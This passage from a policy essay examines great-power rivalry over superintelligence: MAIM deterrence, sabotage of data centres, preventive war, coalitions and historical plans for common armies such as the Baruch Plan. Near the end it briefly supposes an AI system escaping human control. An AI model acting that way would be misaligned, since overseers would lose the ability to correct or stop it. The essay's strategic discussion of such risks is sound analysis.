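The leader would find it hard to protect its data centres. No country can reliably defend one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. Its owner would also struggle to cool or expand it. A government that understood this would expect its project to fail and would not start a race for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in this position, even without a treaty.

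The paper suggests several ways to make the standoff less dangerous. Governments should tell each other in advance which actions would provoke which responses. They should build large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and agree not to fortify the centres. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly limited their own defences so that neither could expect to attack without suffering retaliation. Rivals could also demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that reported only whether a site was breaking the rules. The standoff is meant to last long enough for states to agree on safer arrangements, not for decades.

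Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it attacks before its rival has done anything to it. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, the sabotage can therefore work even if nobody finds out who did it. But the state has to judge whether a research project has become intolerable, which is much harder than telling whether a bomb has gone off.

### Whether sabotage would work

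Hendrycks wants states to make fully automated AI research their threshold for intervening. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. AI takes over a little more of the research each year, so a company could cross the threshold without taking any single step that justified an attack. A model built for ordinary programming might also surprise its developers by being good at AI research, and foreign spies would know less than the developers do. Inspections would help, but a government would first have to threaten an attack to get them, and without them it could not tell when to carry out the threat.

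Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. A small act of sabotage could also warn a government that it was approaching the limit.

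The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, and the attacker would know it had done something extreme. An AI company that raised the automated share of its research from 60% to 70% might think it had done nothing unusual. Vague threats are therefore likely to deter an open national project to build superintelligence more than they deter ordinary commercial progress, though either could produce superintelligence.

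Experts also disagree on whether a faster race would make this problem better or worse. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states cannot tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, replies in effect that racing makes companies neglect safety and security. A faster race would also give a state that relied on sabotage less time to discover the project and choose a target.

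The effects of even well-aimed sabotage might not last. According to MIRI, developers who discovered a corrupted training run could go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably damaged only about 11% of the Iranian uranium centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and owners, and operators who noticed an attack could stop it from spreading by switching off the power. In the war games Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either.

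Sabotage could still work by delaying a project rather than stopping it forever. If China is six months behind and each successful attack delays the United States by two months, three attacks would close the gap. But if the United States answers each attack with one that delays China by two months, the gap stays the same. Sabotage helps the trailing side only if that side can do more damage than it suffers, or if both sides come to prefer an agreement to continued attacks.

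Analysts at RAND raised another problem, which is that a government loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or a rival destroys it. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to the leader and having no project is worth 0. Even with a 90% chance of being sabotaged, racing is worth 10 on average, so the leader races. If a failed race also meant a loss of 20, from wasted money and damage to other things the leader valued, racing would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 20 = −8, and the leader would do better to stop. Sabotage that destroys only the project may therefore not deter the leader.

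Adding broader punishment strengthens the threat but raises the risk of war. MIRI considers this the likely result if delays alone cannot deter a state that hopes to win everything. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the danger comes from the race, and that frightened states would attack one another with or without their theory. They think agreed warnings and gradual steps would make such attacks less chaotic. They add that a determined leading state would at least have to spend money on protection, and that its rivals could tell what it intended if it refused to negotiate.

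Abandoning MAIM would not remove the reasons to attack, but that does not mean governments could control the escalation once attacks began. No nuclear power has bombed another's most valuable industry and then negotiated over the next step. A government might also see an attack on a data centre as the start of an attack on its armed forces, which could depend on the same computers.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely this is. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. He then gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens.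 These numbers are personal judgements, but the plan does require China's leaders to understand the threat, act on it, and frighten the American government without provoking it too much.

### Preventive war

A state that no longer trusted sabotage could attack the leader openly while it still had a chance. The commitment problem explains why a declining state might do this, and people have considered such attacks before. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it had many atomic bombs. In the early 1960s, American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear programme. The United States attacked neither country, and both built nuclear arsenals.

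An attack on American AI would be a much larger operation than a raid on a few laboratories. Mueller lists chip factories, power stations, data centres and researchers among the possible targets. The most extreme method Delaney discusses is exploding nuclear weapons high above the country, which would kill few people directly but send out an electromagnetic pulse that damaged electronics across a wide area. He thinks a few such explosions might set American AI back by years. The American president would have minutes to decide whether they were the start of a full nuclear attack.

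Nuclear weapons make preventive war less attractive because they make attacking more dangerous. They also make falling behind less frightening, since a weaker state can still deter invasion. In the earlier example, State B could expect 30 from war now, but at most 20 if it waited for State A to grow stronger. Suppose both have nuclear weapons, and war now carries a 5% chance of a nuclear disaster that B counts as a loss of 1,000. War is now worth 30 − 50 = −20 to B, so waiting is better.

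The answer changes if B believes that A's AI will soon be able to destroy B's nuclear weapons. If waiting carries more than a 4% chance of an equally terrible defeat, it is worth less than −20, and B should attack. War could therefore depend on whether a government puts that chance at 3% or 5%, and nobody can estimate it reliably. Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. Fearon may be right that nuclear deterrence would survive, but frightened governments might still attack if they don't believe it would.

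Mueller describes three broad ways for a leading state to prevent such an attack. It can protect its AI industry, but this is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever is left undefended. It can threaten to retaliate, which works better against missiles than against sabotage that nobody can trace. Retaliating in kind may not be enough either, since a country that is losing the race may be willing to sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a better one. Lastly, the leader can make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology, showing rivals what it is doing, or deliberately leaving its data centres exposed. Leaving them exposed conflicts with protecting them, so a government can't fully do both.

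Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it has a large nuclear arsenal but little prospect of catching up in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might choose preventive war if it could neither disrupt the leading project nor steal from it. An agreement between the United States and China would not remove this danger, and might increase it by leaving Russia with nobody to side with.

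### States that stay out

If the United States and China formed a coalition to control advanced AI, they would have to worry about what other states might do. Expecting every other nuclear power to join would be optimistic. If each of the other seven had an independent 90% chance of joining, the chance of all seven joining would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. As AI made science easier, countries without nuclear weapons might also learn to build comparable weapons, such as an engineered disease.

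The coalition could try to make itself invulnerable. It would need to intercept every missile, find every smuggled bomb, and protect everyone from diseases that did not exist yet. Protecting people from new diseases might mean asking them to live in sealed buildings or to let machines they did not understand circulate in their blood. Voters would soon ask why they had to accept this when their government could stop a much weaker country from making such diseases.

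The coalition could instead intervene in countries that might become dangerous. It could offer each of them independence and a share of the wealth from AI in return for accepting surveillance and giving up its worst weapons. If a country refused, the coalition could watch it anyway and disable those weapons, perhaps with tiny drones that cut the wiring in its missiles. A coalition with very capable AI would probably choose intervention over perfect defence, which would have to work everywhere for as long as the threat lasted. A government that thought of itself as peaceful could therefore end up disarming other countries by force.

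Against a nuclear state, though, intervention would be the disarming strike that Fearon considers so difficult. The coalition would have good reason to bargain with Russia or North Korea, but much less with a country without nuclear weapons. Governments that expected this might try to get such weapons before the coalition was ready.

Proposals to ban superintelligence also rely on force. In 2023, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that members may have to use military force against a country that ignores all other pressure, even if this leads to war. It recommends making the threat very clear, so that no government builds superintelligence thinking the others are bluffing. But it predicts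 that force would rarely be needed, because leaders who believed superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children, would not want to build it.

The page cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent, and it shows that a powerful state may attack another country's technology before it becomes a weapon. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the United States was not asking a country of equal strength to give up its most valuable industry. The case supports enforcement against a weaker state much better than against China, Russia or the United States. The ban would be hardest to enforce against leaders who thought superintelligence had a 95% chance of making their country rich and powerful and only a 5% chance of killing everyone. According to the page, some of them might take that gamble.

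Whether outsiders would accept the benefits and guarantees of sovereignty that Forethought recommends depends on how much they would trust the promise. Suppose an outsider's present position is worth 40, and it expects to be left with 10 if the coalition succeeds and treats it badly. If it attacks the project, it has a 50% chance of keeping its 40 and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing, so attacking is worth 20. If it thinks there is a 50% chance that the coalition will keep its promises, the coalition has to offer 30 to make peace as attractive as attacking (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 20). If it thinks the chance is only 25%, the coalition has to offer 50, which is more than the outsider has today.

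AI might create enough wealth to make even the larger offer affordable. But a government that feared losing its independence might not give it up for any amount of money, so the coalition would also have to make its promises easier to believe. Delaney suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and have the AI block any attempt to create a successor without that rule. Outsiders would then have to check that the rule was real and that nobody could remove it, the same difficulty that states would face when inspecting an AI enforcer.

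Forethought wants to share benefits with authoritarian countries but is reluctant to give them much formal power over the project. This may be sensible for democracies, but China or Russia would have to rely on the goodwill of governments that distrust them. They could feel safer if the coalition gave them some benefits early, before it became too strong to challenge, and let them keep their nuclear weapons. The coalition would then have to accept that it had no monopoly on force.

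## Have states ever given up their armies to a common authority?

No great power has ever given up its army to an authority it did not expect to lead. Smaller states have, usually because they feared a common enemy or had just lost a war. In the mid-twentieth century, governments drew up several plans to put forces or weapons under common control. Those plans failed because of disputes that would also arise over an AI enforcer.

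### Plans that failed

Article 43 of the United Nations Charter (1945) commits members to make troops available to the Security Council under agreements negotiated with it. The chiefs of staff of the five permanent members were to direct the force. By April 1947 they had agreed on many general principles, but not on what each country should contribute. The United States wanted each of the five to supply what it did best, which would have made the Americans the main source of ships and aircraft. The Soviet Union wanted equal contributions, so that no country could dominate. The five also disagreed about where to station the troops between operations. No member has ever signed an Article 43 agreement. Even if the force had been created, it could not have acted against any of the permanent members, because each could have vetoed its use.

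Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new atomic energy commission, asked for much more, though only for one weapon. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech he gave that June, he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium, run every plant able to make material for bombs, and license less dangerous work. This would have made inspection easier, because any dangerous plant outside the Authority's control would have been a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority also had to lead the world in atomic research, or it might not recognise a new way of making a bomb. An AI enforcer would have to stay ahead of national laboratories for the same reason.

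Baruch took most of this from a report that Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal had submitted in March. He added automatic punishment for violations (Carnegie Endowment, 2005) and insisted that no permanent member could veto it. He reasoned that a country might have a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, which left little time for debate. But the Authority would have had no army. Punishing the Soviet Union by force would have meant a war fought by the other members and led by the United States, the only one with atomic bombs. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly and then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

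The order of the steps was just as hard to accept, because the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would dispose of its bombs only when the system of control was working, after the Soviet Union had let inspectors in. Five days after Baruch presented it, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), relayed the Soviet plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, which only the United States had. In December, ten of the commission's 12 members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept Baruch's plan from going any further.

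Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other, expected different things and had conflicting interests around the world. They also find that the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in the idea by mid-1946. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Boudreaux and colleagues drew the lesson for AI that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. That would count against an enforcer designed in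 America even if the design were good.

France's plan for a European army had a narrower purpose. In 1950 the United States wanted German soldiers to help defend Western Europe against the Soviet Union, but France, which Germany had occupied during the Second World War, did not want another German army. Prime Minister René Pleven proposed a common European army instead. In May 1952, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty to create the European Defence Community, which was to last fifty years. All West German soldiers would serve in the common army, while France could keep separate forces for its colonies. NATO's supreme commander, an American general, would lead the army in wartime.

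West Germany and the three smallest members ratified the treaty, but on 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly voted 319 to 264 to stop considering it. Followers of Charles de Gaulle refused to dissolve the French army into a foreign-led one, Communists opposed an alliance against Moscow, and many other deputies did not want to arm Germans at all. Britain had declined to join, so France would have had no other large power to help it balance Germany. The Soviet threat also seemed smaller than in 1950, because Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended. In 1955 West Germany joined NATO with an army of its own, which the deputies had accepted more readily than the loss of the French army.

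The most ambitious plan came from the two superpowers. In September 1961, the American John McCloy and the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin agreed on principles for abolishing national armies. States would keep only the forces needed to maintain order at home and would supply troops to a UN peace force. Disarmament would proceed in verified stages, none of which would give either side an advantage. After the agreement, the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb in history, and the General Assembly later welcomed the principles unanimously.

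McCloy and Zorin had left out the hardest point, which was whether inspectors could check the weapons each side kept as well as those it destroyed. The Americans wanted these checks because watching a state destroy 100 missiles does not reveal how many it has left. Soviet leaders called this spying. They also had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared, and inspectors would have learned the number and locations. The two sides also could not agree on who would command the peace force. The Soviets wanted Western, communist and neutral countries to share the command equally. By 1963 the two governments had turned to smaller agreements, such as a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

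*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The United States could give up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it had nuclear ones. AI that can design weapons, plan operations and run factories has no obvious substitute.

### How unions acquired armies

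The thirteen American states came closest to giving up their armies by agreement. Under their first constitution, Congress could ask the states for soldiers and money but could not make them provide either. When indebted farmers in Massachusetts rebelled in 1786, Congress failed to raise enough troops, and Boston merchants paid for the militia that defeated them. The Constitution of 1787 let Congress tax citizens and raise its own army. The states agreed not to keep regular troops in peacetime without Congress's consent, but they kept their militias and appointed the officers. James Madison, writing in *The Federalist*, assured the states that a federal army of at most 30,000 men would face a militia of nearly half a million.

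Madison's assurance also meant that the union had no monopoly on force. In 1812, several New England governors refused to send their militias to fight Britain. After Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, eleven southern states that feared for slavery left the union. They seized federal arsenals and built an army around their militias, while the regular federal army had only about 16,000 men. At least 620,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. The Constitution had not said whether a state could leave, and the northern victory settled that it could not. In 1957, the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard, the successor to its militia, to keep nine black pupils out of a school. President Eisenhower then took command of the Guard, and the governor did not resist.

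Prussia united Germany mainly by force. In 1866 it defeated Austria and Austria's German allies, annexed several of those allies, and brought the rest of the north into a confederation whose troops it commanded. The southern states joined during the war against France in 1870 and 1871. Bavaria, the largest of them, kept its own army and war ministry in peacetime, but in war its troops came under the Prussian king, who was now German emperor. The Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, secretly paid Bavaria's indebted king, using money confiscated from the king of Hanover. Prussia had about three-fifths of the new empire's people and enough votes in its upper house to block any change to the constitution. Bavaria lost its separate army only in 1919, after Germany's defeat in the First World War.

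Bavaria consented, but mainly because independence next to Prussia no longer looked safe. A country with a large lead in AI could bring weaker states into its order in the same way, by defeating one or two and then offering the others money, ceremonial privileges and control over their own affairs. Such an order would be partly imposed and partly agreed, and the states that joined might find it hard to tell how freely they had done so.

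The members of the European Union have pooled much of their law and money without forming a common army. In 2021, the EU's court fined Poland €1 million a day in a dispute over the discipline of judges, and the European Commission later deducted the money from Poland's EU funds. Such penalties work only on a member that wants to stay. When Britain left in 2020, the other members bargained hard over the terms, but nobody considered using troops. The EU has had multinational battlegroups ready since 2007 and has never sent one into combat. Members may have been willing to pool so much because each still had its own army and could leave.

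### The American atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not impose a world order. This is the closest historical test of the view that a leading power would impose one. Historians disagree about why the United States did not.

One explanation is that the early American nuclear force was weak. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a history of how Soviet leaders behaved during the American nuclear monopoly, gives the number of American warheads as two in 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay ordered a practice attack later that year, no crew hit the target. The Soviet army had about 175 divisions, and American officials thought it could overrun continental Europe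 in around six months. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a 1949 report for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, which estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of the country's industry but might unite its people against the United States. The United States could therefore have had to fight a land war even after killing millions of people with atomic bombs.

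Another explanation is that Americans were unwilling to strike first. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the political scientist George Quester argued in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) that a liberal democracy could not start a war of mass destruction in cold blood. But Gentile describes generals and a navy secretary who argued for preventive war, and in 1947 the Joint Chiefs asked President Truman to consider changing policy to allow the United States to strike first. Truman never made this official policy, and wrote in his memoirs that war prevents nothing "except peace". The air force removed General Orvil Anderson from his post in 1950 after he recommended preventive war in an interview. So political leaders, and a public that disliked striking first, restrained the officers who wanted to attack.

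American leaders also thought they had more time. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered 1953 the most likely year for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The American nuclear monopoly had already brought some benefits without a war. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran, and did not escalate when American and British aircraft broke his blockade of Berlin. Fear of the bomb probably contributed to this caution, though historians have little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the risk of an American nuclear attack when deciding what to do about Berlin.

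If the United States held back mainly out of weakness, its nuclear monopoly is poor evidence of how a leader would act if its AI could disarm its rivals. If Americans mainly recoiled from mass killing, that restraint might also disappear, because on the imposition view, conquest would cause few deaths. Quester doubted that a preventive war would have solved the problem of nuclear weapons for good, but an AI system that could monitor every laboratory might make a victory last. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more nuclear weapons do little for a state's strategic position once it can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further gains stop mattering much. A leader in AI would therefore have more reason to fear waiting than Truman did. It might still wait if it misjudged how long its lead would last or was satisfied with influence.

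### Russell's forecast

Bertrand Russell did not expect the atomic monopoly to last, and he wanted the West to use it. Greenspan, introducing Russell's first known comment on the atomic bomb, writes that Russell considered three routes to world government. First, all nations might give up their power by contract, which Russell dismissed. Second, the United States might set up a world government by force. Third, a single power might dominate after another world war.

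Bertrand Russell's plan was to threaten war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, points out that until 1947 Russell said publicly that he expected the threat to work, so he was not calling for an attack he expected to happen. In 1947 he considered it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. But in May 1948 he wrote in a private letter that he did not think the Russians would yield without war.

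In his essay *The Future of Mankind*, which UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950, Russell predicted that before the end of the century, unless something quite unforeseeable occurred, humanity would die out, fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or come under one government with a monopoly on all the major weapons. None of these had happened by 2000.

In an online exchange in 2026, a writer who expected AI to concentrate military power in one place defended Russell's reasoning. The writer argued that Russell had expected technology to keep accelerating, but it slowed down. Hydrogen bombs were still the strongest weapons in 2000, and nobody could reliably intercept the missiles that carried them. If AI makes technology accelerate again, Russell's prediction may come true late. A critic replied that Russell had expected war as soon as the Soviet Union had a considerable store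 of atomic bombs, without further inventions. Another participant thought American dominance in 2000 came close to the single order Russell had in mind, but the United States could not have disarmed Russia or China even then.

The dates favour the critic, because weapons improved fastest in the years just after Russell made his forecast, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, and in 1961 it exploded a bomb more than 3,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Russell had underestimated how much each country would fear a war once both could retaliate, and he did not foresee that they would agree in 1972 to limit their missile defences. Luck also helped. By some accounts, a Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, stopped his submarine from firing a nuclear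 torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Russell later changed his mind about whether such a war could be won, but he still argued for world government in a speech titled *Only world government can prevent the war nobody can win* (Russell, 1958).

We can't tell from one century how likely Russell's three outcomes were. Suppose someone in 1950 thought the chance that at least one of them would happen by 2000 was equally likely to be 90% or 50%. The chance of escaping all three would then be 10% or 50%. After 2000, that person should give the 90% estimate a one-in-six chance of being right (10 out of 60), down from one in two. Russell could therefore still have been right about the danger, and his reasoning would regain much of its force if AI made nuclear retaliation unreliable.

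### Fewer states, and Wendt's world state

Bostrom's argument for an eventual singleton relied on political units growing larger over time. The anthropologist Robert Carneiro quantified that trend in 1978, estimating that the world had about 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC and predicting a single world state by around 2300. The UN has 193 members today, so the number has halved about every 260 years. At that rate, it would take roughly another 2,000 years to reach one, so Carneiro's date requires the decline to speed up.

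Since 1945, states have tended to break up rather than merge. The UN began with 51 members, and most of the later ones emerged from empires that broke up. In 1920, the British Empire ruled about a quarter of the world's land and people, and no state rules as much today. Many of the earlier mergers happened by conquest, which nuclear weapons have made much more dangerous. The political scientist William Riker argued in *Federalism* (1964) that states that unite by bargaining usually do so because they cannot resist a military threat, or seize a chance to expand, on their own. A world authority would have no foreign enemy to unite its members.

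Alexander Wendt, an American theorist of international relations, nevertheless argued in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003) that the anarchy between states must eventually end. In his account, one pressure is that weapons become more destructive, which makes war harder to bear. The other, an idea he took from the philosopher Hegel, is that people and states want others to recognise them as equals and will fight those who refuse. He thought these pressures push the world through five stages, only the last of which is stable.

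| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | No limits on war or conquest | States that others threaten or conquer fight for recognition |
| Society of states | One another's legal right to exist | War is still allowed, and its victims demand protection |
| World society | A duty to settle disputes peacefully | Nobody has to help the victim of a state that attacks anyway |
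| Collective security | A duty to defend any member under attack | Members can still withhold their help or leave |
| World state | A common monopoly on force, with binding decisions | Wendt considers this stage stable |

The United Nations has some features of collective security on paper, but the failure of Article 43 left each government free to decide whether to fight. Wendt's world state would not need one army or one ruler. Countries could keep their own forces as long as their governments could no longer decide alone when to use them. He guessed that a world state would arrive within 100 to 200 years.

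Vaughn Shannon objected in 2005 that this theory leaves too little room for choice, since leaders can see where a process is heading and refuse to continue. Wendt answered that people can choose the route and the pace, but that each stage short of a world state will remain unstable. That reply assumes a world state would be stable, but it too could break up in a civil war, as the United States nearly did. The desire for recognition can also lead to smaller units. Algerians and Lithuanians wanted others to recognise them as equals, and both gained new states and new armies.

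### What an AI enforcer would change

In most of these cases, states worried about who would control the common force. Soviet leaders saw American power behind Baruch's Authority, French deputies saw German divisions inside the European army, and Bavaria's soldiers went to war under a Prussian king. An AI enforcer that none of the states controlled would have no nationality, which would weaken this worry, although its engineers and chips would still come from particular countries.

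An AI inspector could also have eased the 1961 dispute. It could have counted the missiles each side kept and reported only whether the number was within the limit, so the Americans would not have learned how few the Soviet Union had or where they were. An enforcer with its own forces could have provided the immediate punishment that Baruch wanted.

States might also worry less about who would next control a common army if an AI with a fixed mandate ran it. Southern US states had lived under federal authority for seventy years, but began to secede after Lincoln, whom they feared, was elected to lead it. An AI enforcer would not change with each election, but states would instead fear an authority that is never replaced.

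States that founded a common enforcer would still be unequal. Baruch and Gromyko disagreed over the order of disarmament because the United States had bombs and the Soviet Union did not, and a neutral machine would still have needed a sequence to follow. It could have taken custody of American bombs and Soviet uranium on the same day, but the Americans would still have known how to make a bomb. A country that leads in AI would also keep its engineers and their knowledge after it handed over its weapons. A shared danger would not necessarily make governments set such differences aside. Many people in 1946 saw the bomb as the common enemy, yet each government feared its rival more. An AI system that escaped human control might frighten governments enough to unite, but they would have to do so before it became too strong to stop.

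States would also still fear being unable to leave, perhaps more than before. The French treaty was for fifty years, and European Union members may leave when they like. The American Constitution did not say whether a state could leave, which probably made it easier for thirteen suspicious states to ratify. Americans could put off that question for seventy years before they fought over it, but the founders of an AI enforcer would have to answer it before they disarmed.
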